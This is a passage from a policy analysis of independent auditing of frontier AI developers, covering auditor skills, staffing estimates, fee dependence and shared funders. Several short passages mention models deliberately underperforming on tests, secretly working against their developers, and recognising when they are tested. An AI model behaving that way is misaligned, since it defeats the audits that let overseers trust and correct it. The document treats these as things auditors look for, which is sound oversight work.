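Governments also have their own staff. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British evaluation team, which the institute began to build in November 2023, as one of the largest in the world. Such a team can ease a shortage of model testers, but it is a less obvious source of auditors. Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private organisations, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with new models. They would have governments set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. A public institute that both conducted audits and oversaw private auditors would be supervising its own competitors.

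### What accountants and specialists each lack

Suppose a developer's safety plan requires it to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, and a named executive must approve the result. An accounting firm would know to list the year's releases, select a sample, and confirm that each has a test report dated before the release and signed by the right person. But the firm might not notice that the testers asked the model only simple questions, or that they tested a version with safeguards that the released model lacked. A specialist evaluator would probably spot both faults, but might not ask for the full list of releases and so might miss a model that the company released without any test.

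The Illinois duty resembles an attestation, the signed conclusion that an accounting firm gives at the end of such work. James and Chase Malackowski argue in The Korea Times that the large accounting firms already know how to audit an organisation against a stated set of controls, and they expect these firms to hire technical staff without much trouble. They see the difficulty as fitting expertise about frontier models into a method that satisfies both auditing standards and the rules on independence. Specialist evaluators have plenty of technical depth but test models instead of attesting to compliance, and standards bodies supply methods but don't audit anyone. The Malackowskis have a commercial interest in this gap, but their description matches what the two groups do today.

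Accenture's work for Anthropic does little to close this gap. Anthropic is bringing in people from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Accenture is not signing an opinion on whether Anthropic kept its promises, although such a large firm presumably has other staff who know how to write one.

Teaching evaluators to sample records is probably easier than teaching accountants to recognise a bad test for deception. The evaluators' ties to developers are harder to fix. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on trial risk assessments, so if evaluators couldn't audit developers with whom they had past research ties, METR could audit only xAI among the five developers considered here.

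Some parts of an audit suit experienced auditors better, and others suit technical specialists. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes three ways to examine how a developer trained a model: testing intermediate versions of the model, inspecting the data and rewards used in training, and reviewing a record of what the developer changed during training and why. Apollo thinks these may require different skills and different outside organisations. Reviewing the record of changes is closest to ordinary audit work, and an experienced auditor with a technical adviser could probably do much of it. Inspecting training data requires specialists, and few outsiders have had the chance to practise it.

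Many other firms sell AI assurance to ordinary businesses, for example by checking a hiring tool for bias or a bank's chatbot for errors. Surveys of the AI assurance market that count these firms can make the supply of frontier auditors look much larger than it is. The firms' clients mostly use models built by someone else, and Brundage and colleagues note that an audit of such a business is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. Even at their moderate level of assurance (AAL-2), auditors of the model rerun some of the developer's own tests, look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and use statistical signatures to confirm that customers receive the same model that is being audited. They also examine records of how the developer allocates its computing power. A firm that has only tested finished products has no experience with most of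 this work.

A partnership would be the quickest way to combine the skills. An accounting firm could lead the audit and sign the opinion, while specialists under contract judged the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia where no single auditor has enough expertise, and the FAR.AI consortium is some evidence that evaluators can work this way. The Illinois Act seems to allow it, since its competence test refers to experience contracting experts as well as employing them. But a partnership does not add to the number of specialists. If three accounting firms all plan to hire the same five people, a regulator could count three qualified auditors when there is only one team of specialists.

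### A formula for demand

The number of auditors needed depends on how many developers there are, how often auditors examine each one, and how long an audit takes. A person-month, one person's full-time work for a month, is a convenient unit of effort.

auditors needed = developers × audits of each developer per year × person-months per audit ÷ working months per person per year

Apollo's forthcoming assessment at OpenAI gives a starting point for estimating how much labour deep audits need. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, or 24 person-months. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models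 have not attempted it when used inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four areas of risk:

- misuse, such as cyberattacks or the development of weapons
- unintended behaviour, including deception and loss of control
- information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
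- social harms, such as emotional dependence on AI or encouragement of self-harm

If each of five developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had one deep audit a year in each area, and every audit took as much work as Apollo's, the 20 audits would take 480 person-months. With 11 working months a year per auditor, that would require about 44 people.

The size of the Apollo project, 24 person-months, is at least consistent with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $1 million or more for a moderate-assurance audit. A $1 million budget would come to about $42,000 per person-month, which has to cover computing and overheads as well as pay.

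Every number in the calculation is debatable, and the next table shows how changing one of them affects the result if the others stay the same.

| Change to the deep case | Full-time people |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Auditors have nine working months a year, not 11 | 53 |
| Three areas of risk, leaving out social harms | 33 |
| Seven developers, adding Amazon and Microsoft | 61 |
| Each audit takes half the effort (12 person-months) | 22 |
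| Each audit takes twice the effort (48 person-months) | 87 |
| Two audits a year in each area | 87 |
| A team of six stays all year in each area (72 person-months) | 131 |

The length of the working year hardly affects the estimate, although 11 months is generous because it leaves little time for training, illness or gaps between contracts. The number of developers matters more, but it cannot rise very far because few companies can afford to train such models. Seven is a reasonable upper figure for now, since Brundage and colleagues' comparison of companies' safety policies included only Amazon and Microsoft besides these five. Leaving out social harms would match the law more closely, because in the same comparison the frontier AI laws of California and New York did not cover them at all.

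The estimate is uncertain mainly because nobody knows the effort per audit or the number of audits a year to within a factor of two. The Apollo project's 24 person-months are planned rather than recorded, and they cover much less than one full area of risk. ITPro reports that METR will look for other misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. All three projects concern unintended behaviour, so auditing that whole area would take more than 24 person-months.

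The number of models also adds to the work. A frontier developer keeps many versions of its models, including partly trained copies, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship model could miss the company's riskiest system, even if their opinion of the flagship is correct. Similarly, an auditor who checks only the security of the public service could miss poorly protected model weights.

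How often audits are needed is uncertain because results go out of date as the company changes its models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose examining what changes slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, at set intervals, and using event-triggered reviews and automated monitoring for the rest. This would take less work than repeating every deep audit several times a year, but more than the single yearly audit in the deep case.

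Automation could reduce the effort. Transluce uses AI to study AI on a scale people could not manage by hand. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in took two employees and a contractor, who made heavy use of models. Models can read thousands of transcripts quickly, and experience should make second and third audits faster than the first. People will still have to decide what to look for, question staff and take responsibility for the conclusion. Audited models that have learned to recognise tests may slow some of this work. On balance, the estimate of 44 looks more likely to be too low than too high for audits that cover all four areas.

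### Comparing deep audits with the supply

METR, Apollo and Transluce together employ at most about 108 people. About half of METR's staff, or slightly more, are technical. If the same is true of the other two, the three organisations have roughly 54 technical staff. If all of them worked only on audits, there would be ten more than the deep case requires. If they spent half their time on audits, they would provide the equivalent of 27 full-time people, 17 too few.

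This comparison leaves out SecureBio, FAR.AI, Faculty, the government institutes and security companies, so the real gap may be smaller. It also treats all specialists as interchangeable, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Each area of risk would need about 11 people across the five developers. METR, Apollo and Transluce could supply that many for unintended behaviour without much difficulty, but they have no comparable expertise in biological weapons or in the psychology of people who become dependent on chatbots. Information security has more established auditors, but they would have to learn how to protect model weights against thieves with the resources of a state.

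A government that wants deep audits soon should therefore count specialists separately for each area. It could begin by requiring audits of unintended behaviour, where the experienced teams are, and of the parts of information security that existing auditors understand. Requiring all four areas at once would probably produce one or two good audits and several weak ones.

### A lighter yearly check

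The Illinois audit is a smaller job, because the auditor only has to check whether the developer complied with one section of the Act. A team might consist of two people with audit experience, who would examine decision records and interview staff, and two engineers, who would rerun a sample of tests. If all four worked for two months, the audit would take eight person-months. Auditing five developers would then take 40 person-months a year, or 3.6 full-time people.

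The eight person-months are an assumption, because nobody has done an Illinois audit yet. Two months is a plausible length. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists earlier risk assessment exercises from February to March and from August to October 2026, and those dealt with harder questions than whether a company followed its plan. The first audits may take longer, because auditors will have to work out what counts as sufficient evidence, and the Act lets developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to read documents on the premises. If each audit took 24 person-months, as Apollo's project did, five audits would still require only 11 people.

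Both this estimate and the deep one spread the work evenly over the year, but developers may want their audits at the same time. If all five developers had their Illinois audits in the same two months, the audits would require 20 people at once, and 20 deep audits in the same four months would require 120. A developer can reduce the risk of not finding an auditor by booking early and choosing a different part of the year from its competitors. Regulators could help by giving companies different deadlines.

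The number of firms matters as well as the number of people. In principle, one firm with four employees could do all five Illinois audits in turn. Developers would then have no choice of auditor, regulators would be reluctant to suspend the only one, and a single conflict of interest could leave a company with nobody to hire. Giving every developer a choice of three eligible firms would take at least three teams of four, or 12 people. Some firms will be ineligible because of their ties, so the market would need more than three. For the light audit, the likely shortage is of eligible firms with both kinds of skill.

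### Whether the field lacks people or customers

Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now". CNBC's article gives METR's small staff as an example. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made a similar complaint after the news that METR would place six researchers inside Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in comments published by Global Security Mag. Krell compared them with the resident teams of examiners at large banks, which have rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss things as a result.

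The deep case supports Krell if an audit means examining the whole company. Four areas at 24 person-months each come to 96 person-months, which would occupy about nine people for a year at one developer. But six people can answer a narrow question well, and their report will be useful if it makes clear how narrow the question was. The comparison with banks is also a little unfair, since AI auditing is new and bank examiners had decades to develop their methods.

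Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, leading cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise. They think a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation is missing. They favour the FRONTIER Act because they expect its licensing scheme to create a market that attracts engineers, security researchers and auditors. Freedman runs Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the bill, so he has a reason to present a lack of demand as the problem.

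At least some capable people will choose evaluating AI models over building them if somebody pays them to. Vals AI hired more than 20 people in under a year and raised $40 million. Transluce lists former Google DeepMind scientists and startup founders among its technical staff. It also says that it regularly competes with top AI companies for staff "and win[s]", although this claim comes from a fundraising page, where it would have reason to leave out failed recruitment.

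METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, more than five times its contributions for the whole of 2024. Its staff has not grown nearly as fast. This suggests that money alone will not produce a large team within a few months, but it doesn't prove that suitable people are scarce, because the money is recent and hiring takes time.

Neither money nor a legal duty is enough by itself to give outsiders expertise in examining training runs. Apollo's paper on training runs acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders can expect to learn. Outsiders need access to training to build that expertise, but developers hesitate to give access to people who lack it. Apollo suggests starting with small joint projects on old training runs or narrow slices of data, where a leak would do less damage. If this is right, the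 supply of experts in the most sensitive work depends on how many outsiders get access in the next year or two.

Freedman and Hadfield write that most expertise in frontier AI safety is in the companies that build the models. An auditor that needs 20 specialists quickly will probably hire some of them from these companies. This would bring more people into auditing, but the recruits would still have loyalties to their former employers and might own shares in them.

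The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Freedman and Hadfield are probably right about yearly compliance checks: about a dozen suitable people could do one, and firms will assemble teams once customers have to pay for them. Werbach and Krell are closer to the truth about deep audits, because the experienced groups are small and access limits how fast they can train others. Transluce's plans offer an early test. If it has more than 40 staff by September 2027 and its new employees can work on unreleased models, the argument that demand creates supply will look much stronger. If it has the money but still falls well short, the constraint is probably a shortage of skilled people.

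### Signs of a shortage

The same few organisations receive much of the work. METR, for example, has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But developers may choose a familiar evaluator because it has a longer record and already knows how to handle confidential material, so repeated names are weak evidence of a shortage by themselves. Evaluators turning down work for lack of staff, or developers waiting months for a team, would be stronger evidence. A regulator could ask both groups every year how often this happens.

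Short testing periods are easier to document. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model over five business days but got only four, and did less as a result. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers say they sometimes have days where they used to have weeks. They may also have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

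Hiring more evaluators would not solve these problems. A second team on the same capped connection would mostly get in the way of the first. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testing periods are short and access is limited because developers let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. When an evaluator asks for more time, a regulator should find out whether the evaluator's staff were busy elsewhere or the developer provided the model too late. Examining models during training would help in both cases. It would spread the demand for evaluators more evenly over the year, and Apollo argues that it can be done without delaying a release.

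A narrow scope can also have several causes. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run, which may be a sensible place to start. In other cases the obstacle is money rather than staff. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that to do this responsibly the company would have to buy information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it.

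As the Illinois deadline approaches, a shortage of auditors may show up as unqualified firms entering the market. The Act's competence test is loose, developers face fines if they have no auditor, and a new firm can call itself an AI auditor without anyone's permission. A buyer should ask for the names of the people who will do the work, which of them have examined an unreleased model or reviewed a developer's risk report, which have signed an audit before, and whether they appear in other firms' bids. The buyer should also check the number of person-months in the bid. A firm that offers to cover all ten subjects of a frontier developer's safety plan in three or four person-weeks is planning either to automate much of the work, which it should be able to explain, or to read the documents and take the developer's word for the rest.

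## Checking who pays the auditor

A firm with the right people may still depend on the developer it audits for much of its income. An auditor that worked only for the five frontier developers would get at least 20% of its income from one of them, while financial auditing often treats 10% or 15% as the limit for a single client. A large consulting firm would easily stay under that limit, but it might earn far more from selling a developer's products than from auditing that developer. Anyone choosing an auditor therefore has to check all of its income tied to the developer, not only the audit fee.

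### Why a paying client has power

The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo set out the main economic argument in 1981. An auditor's first audit of a client costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid less than the first audit will cost them and expect to recover the loss later. Suppose a first AI audit costs the auditor $1.5 million, each later one costs $800,000, and the fee is $1 million a year. The auditor loses $500,000 in the first year and then earns $200,000 a year, so it makes an overall profit only after three more audits. A client that can dismiss the auditor can take those later profits away.

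Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that reaches an unwelcome conclusion may still not be hired the next year. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about future work and continued access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator behind California's auditor laws, told Johnson that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

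The same argument explains why having many clients helps. Suppose an auditor that rejects a developer's safety claim loses that client, and one that approves a false claim loses all its clients if it is found out. If the developer provides 20% of the auditor's income, rejecting a false claim costs the auditor that 20%. Approving it costs, on average, the auditor's whole income multiplied by the chance of discovery. The auditor is therefore better off financially rejecting the claim only if that chance is above 20%. In this simple model, the threshold always equals the client's share of the auditor's income, so an auditor with only one client never gains financially by rejecting a claim.

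The model leaves out conscience, fines and the hope of winning new clients, all of which make honesty more attractive. But it assumes that clients would abandon an auditor caught being lenient, and some developers might prefer a lenient one. An AI auditor's chance of being caught is probably low, because outsiders rarely see the evidence behind an audit.

### Experiments on auditors

The auditor in this model weighs its options deliberately, but many real auditors may not notice that they are favouring a client. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction": pressure to favour the client builds gradually, and most professionals go on believing that their decisions are justified. If this is right, an auditor's sincere assurance that money does not affect its judgement is weak evidence of its independence.

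*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the idea on 139 auditors with an average of five years' experience, all from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five short cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company in the cases had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for a potential outside investor in the company. All of them had to decide whether the company's accounting complied with the rules and what the right accounting would be.

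Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. If the imagined employer had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.037, with nine participants excluded at their own request). The first group also valued the companies' accounts more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant. Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* reports that auditors were 30% more likely to side with the client, but it seems to describe the same experiment, so it should not be counted as a second study.

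Eight extra approvals in every hundred doubtful cases is a modest effect, but the participants faced less pressure than real auditors do. They had no real client, no fee at stake, and no need to defend their decisions. They also had reasons to be strict, since they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing Enron. On the other hand, the cases were chosen to be ambiguous, and bias has less effect where the rules are clear. AI audits have no accepted criteria yet, so they are probably closer to the ambiguous cases.

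Some participants worked out the right accounting for themselves before they saw the company's version, but this made no significant difference to the results. An AI auditor therefore probably could not remove the bias just by estimating a model's risk before reading the developer's own report.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues had 112 members of the public play the buyers and sellers of a company, or agents advising them. The agents gave a public valuation and then a private one to the experimenters. They were offered $3 if their private figure was within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate. Their private valuations were also biased towards their clients, which suggests that they believed what they had said in public. However, $3 is a small incentive, and most participants were young adults without an auditor's training.

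In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein concluded that better training and stronger sanctions would not work and that regulators had to eliminate the conflicts of interest. The experiment with professional auditors does not fully support that conclusion, because it did not test training or sanctions, or include a group of auditors that nobody had hired. It compared two kinds of client, and the auditors were stricter when the client wanted to know the truth. For AI auditors, this suggests checking whether whoever pays them would want to hear bad news.

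### Adding up the income

The audit fees are the first thing to check. This requires the auditor's total income in its last full year and the amount that came from the developer, its parent company and its subsidiaries. A forecast for the current year is also needed, because a small firm's largest client may be one it signed last month.

An auditor's financial ties to a developer also include any other paid work, such as consulting, staff training or building tests for its product teams. Accountants have argued that such work helps an auditor understand a complicated client. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed banning a list of these services. After heavy lobbying by the accounting firms, it let most of the consulting continue as long as companies disclosed what they paid for it. Moore and colleagues point out that this did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.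 Disclosure gives readers of an audit useful information, but the auditor still has the same reasons to please the client.

Free computing is harder to value. The buyer can leave out credits used up in an audit, like those METR used for the Hugging Face inquiry, but should count any that the auditor can use for its own research. The list price may overstate the value of these research credits, because the auditor might not have bought as much computing with its own money. The buyer should therefore calculate the share of income with and without the research credits.

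The last thing to check is whether the auditor has a business partnership with the developer. For example, an auditor may run a consulting practice that installs the developer's model for other companies. Those companies pay the auditor, so the money does not appear as income from the developer. But the practice would lose business if the developer ended the partnership, or if a harsh audit put customers off the model.

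The next table applies these steps to an invented firm with $10 million in cash income.

| What the calculation includes | Linked to the developer | Total income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | $0.9 million | $10 million | 9% |
| Audit fee and consulting | $1.4 million | $10 million | 14% |
| The same, plus credits for the firm's own research | $1.9 million | $10.5 million | 18% |
| The same, plus sales of services built on the developer's model | $3.5 million | $10.5 million | 33% |

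The firm could truthfully advertise that only 9% of its income comes from the developer's audit fee, even though a third depends on the developer.

### The revenue test

Brundage and colleagues count revenue from a client as material when it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence. They note that other professions typically set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each one below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each one below 10%.

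With only five frontier developers, an auditor that does no other work would exceed both limits even if it won every contract. Each developer would provide 20% of its income if they all paid equal fees, and the largest share would be higher if they didn't. For example, if four developers paid $1 million each and the fifth paid $2 million, the fifth would provide a third of the auditor's income. Adding Amazon and Microsoft would bring the largest share just under 15%, but only if the auditor worked for all seven companies at nearly equal fees.

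The limit could be raised, which Brundage and colleagues suggest may be necessary because there are so few frontier developers. A limit of 25% would admit a firm with five equal clients. But the reasons for a limit are no weaker in AI than in accounting, and if anything they are stronger, since a lenient AI auditor is probably less likely to be caught. A higher limit makes sense as a temporary measure to keep specialists in the market, provided that the audit report discloses the developer's actual share of the auditor's income.

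The auditor could instead earn more from other work. Suppose each frontier developer pays a fee *F*, and each must provide less than a share *t* of the auditor's total income. An auditor with *n* such clients then needs more than *F* × (1/*t* − *n*) in other income. The table shows this amount for fees of $1 million.

| Frontier clients | Other income needed to stay below 15% | Other income needed to stay below 10% |
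|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than $5.7 million | More than $9 million |
| 3 | More than $3.7 million | More than $7 million |
| 5 | More than $1.7 million | More than $5 million |
| 7 | None | More than $3 million |

An established evaluator can limit the share of its revenue that comes from any one client, but a new one would find this difficult. A strict limit from the first day would keep out a startup whose only income comes from one frontier developer, so regulators could give new firms a few years to comply. Taking on other work takes specialists away from audits, and it makes an auditor less dependent on frontier developers only if someone else pays for it. Donations could provide that outside income instead, unless the donors hold shares in a developer.

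A very large firm can pass this test too easily. A firm with $50 billion in yearly revenue could take $4.9 billion from one developer and stay below 10%. The people doing the audit may work in a small unit that would close without that developer's money, so the buyer should calculate the developer's share of revenue for both the unit and the whole firm.

### Accenture and Anthropic

Checking only the audit fee may miss other business ties between an auditor and an AI company, as Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator shows. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would use Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment ever. The companies also planned to sell a joint product to heads of corporate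 IT and to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that would design new services. The partnership runs for three years on undisclosed financial terms, according to *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* (Szkutak, 2025).

Accenture therefore evaluates Anthropic while also being its customer and selling its products. If Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluation work, found a serious fault in Claude, it would be criticising a product its parent company recommends to clients.

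According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, an average of at least $200 million a year each. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's money will reach Faculty as income. If a quarter of $200 million did, Faculty would receive $50 million a year and would need a total annual income of more than $333 million to keep Anthropic's share of its income below 15%. The same $50 million would be a very small share of Accenture's total income.

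Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks pooled or government money should replace such payments in the long term. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither source exists yet. This is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay an evaluator itself, but it does not explain why it chose one it had so much other business with. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, began similar work at Anthropic within a month.

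On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. AFP reports that they wrote that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture fails that test on almost any reading. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposed a different test, that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might well pass the part about dependence, because it could survive losing Anthropic's business. But a firm that could survive losing a profitable partnership can still try hard to keep it, so the researchers' test is better for large firms.

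It would also exclude more of them. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Deloitte and PwC, two of the four largest accounting firms, belong to the Claude Partner Network, whose members Anthropic supports with programmes, funding and teams. Firms like these could most easily lead the yearly audits in Illinois. Their ties may be much smaller than Accenture's, so a regulator would have to decide how much business counts as significant. It should do so before more accounting firms build practices around particular models.

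If Anthropic also wanted Accenture to sign its yearly Illinois audit, the joint investment could count as a forbidden financial interest. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were still at an early stage in mid-October. That left time to separate Faculty's pay and management from Accenture's sales of Claude.

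### FrontierMath and late disclosure

A smaller payment can also damage trust if it is disclosed late. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a test of very difficult, original mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. The same day, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had funded the test.

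One of Epoch's contractors said that many of the people who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's role, TechCrunch reported in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that this had been a mistake. The contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them.

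Mathematicians lost the chance to decide whether to work on a project OpenAI paid for, and early readers could not take the funding into account. None of this proves that OpenAI misused the problems, but the company could easily have promised in writing not to train on them.

Epoch then published a fuller account of who owned the problems and who had seen them, and withheld the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI. If an OpenAI model did much better on the problems whose solutions the company had seen, outsiders would have reason to suspect that it had been trained on those solutions. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. This shows that Epoch was willing to publish a result its funder would not have liked. The gap is not evidence of cheating, because the higher score could have come from a stronger version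 of the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

### Apollo Research and Vals AI

An evaluator's sources of income are a better guide to its incentives than its legal form. Most evaluators are nonprofits, according to CNBC, but a nonprofit can depend on one client's fees just as a company can. A for-profit firm with hundreds of small customers may find it easier to criticise any one of them.

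Apollo Research began in 2023 as a project sponsored by the charity Rethink Priorities. Selling its monitoring product, Watcher, to ordinary businesses could make Apollo less dependent on developers. But it also gives Apollo a financial interest in alarming results, because businesses will pay more for monitoring if they think agents misbehave. If a frontier developer bought Watcher, Apollo could not credibly audit how well that developer monitors its agents. Anyone relying on Apollo's coming reports on OpenAI should ask what OpenAI pays for the assessment, what else it buys from Apollo, and how much of Apollo's income comes from Watcher.

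Vals AI is a for-profit startup, and the $40 million it raised in August is investment, so it doesn't count as revenue in the revenue test. Suppose a startup has raised $40 million and earns $4 million a year, half of it from one developer. It depends on that developer for 50% of its revenue, even though the developer's $2 million is small compared with the investment. The investment would let the startup lose that client without going bankrupt. But investors expect growth, and a benchmark company can grow by selling services to the developers whose models it ranks. A buyer should find out whether Vals AI sells services to those developers and, if so, how much it earns from them.

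### Documents to ask for

A buyer can request most of the evidence before signing a contract.

| Document | Answers that should worry the buyer |
|---|---|
| Income from each large client over the past three years, with a forecast for this year | The firm gives only a company-wide percentage, or a figure from before it won the developer's contract |
| All contracts with the developer and its affiliates, including unpaid ones | A confidentiality clause prevents the firm from revealing that a contract exists |
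| A record of free credits, with their value, expiry date and permitted uses | Nobody kept a record, or the firm can keep unspent credits for its own research |
| Partnership agreements, including joint products and referral fees | The people leading the audit also have targets for selling the developer's products |
| The audit's budget and fee | The fee is below cost, and the firm expects to make up the loss through later work |
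| The terms for ending or renewing the audit contract | The developer can dismiss the auditor at any time without giving a reason |
| A plan for losing the developer as a client | The firm would have to lay off most of the audit team |

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor considering an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" The last document in the table is the closest thing to an answer. A firm that has thought about losing its largest client can say how many months its reserves would last and what other work its staff would do.

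Some auditors will refuse to share their client list, which can be reasonable because other clients may have asked for confidentiality. An outside accountant could then confirm in writing what share of the auditor's income came from the developer, including credits and partnership sales, without naming other clients. If the auditor refuses this too, the buyer has to take the auditor's word that it is independent.

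## Tracing funders shared by auditors and AI developers

An auditor funded by donations may take no fees from developers, but several of the biggest donors to AI safety invested in Anthropic. A common funder is a donor or investor who supports an auditor and also has a financial or personal stake in a developer it audits. METR does not list Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder of AI safety work, among its donors, and it refuses gifts from developers' staff. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, has taken money from both Coefficient and developers' staff. Epoch AI has received at least $34.6 million from Coefficient since March 2025. Public records are enough to find most ties like these, but they rarely show the size of a donor's stake in a developer.

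### Following a donation to its source

The evaluator's own website is the place to start, because many nonprofits name their main donors there. Tax returns come next. American charities file a Form 990 every year, but the public copy normally omits donors' names, so it is often easier to check the funder's return. A private foundation must list its grants on its Form 990-PF, and a buyer who suspects that a particular foundation funds the evaluator can look for the evaluator's name there.

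| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's funding page | Donors' names, sometimes with dates and amounts | Anonymous donors; the people behind a pooled fund |
| Evaluator's Form 990 | Total donations, spending and reserves | Who gave the money |
| Donor foundation's Form 990-PF | Grants paid and investments | Shares that the donor owns personally or through another entity; the past year or two |
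| Funder's grant database | Date, size and purpose of each grant | Whose money the funder passed on |
| Developer's funding announcements | Names of the main investors | How many shares each one bought, and whether they have sold them |

The same sum can matter more or less depending on how it reached the evaluator, so the buyer should record the route as well as the amount.

- A direct grant gives the donor the most power, because the donor can decline to renew it.
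- A pooled fund collects money from many people, and its managers decide who receives it. A contributor has little say over any one grant, and the evaluator may not know who contributed.
- A past grant to a predecessor, such as the organisation an evaluator split off from, shows an old relationship. It has little effect on the evaluator today unless the donor might give again.

### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

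Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises wealthy donors and directs their grants. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and works closely with Coefficient. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors therefore provided about a fifth of the money, so a buyer who finds a Coefficient grant should ask whose money it was.

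Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but public records do not establish how many Anthropic shares Good Ventures now holds. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarises the foundation's tax returns and reports total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, but it does not list individual shareholdings. A full return, such as Good Ventures' *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023, is the place to look for these, but it may not settle the question because the shares could belong to a related entity. Good Ventures' *Governance* describes the foundation as associated with other entities that make grants and investments.

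The only figure comes from a secondary source, the online reference site Longterm Wiki, which reports that $500 million of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares went to a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. If that vehicle was the foundation, the transfer should appear in its return for the year to June 2026, which it can file as late as May 2027. The $500 million would be about 6% of the total if added to the foundation's June 2024 assets, or about 16% if the shares had since tripled in value and nothing else had changed. This evidence is not enough to establish that Good Ventures depends heavily on Anthropic's share price.

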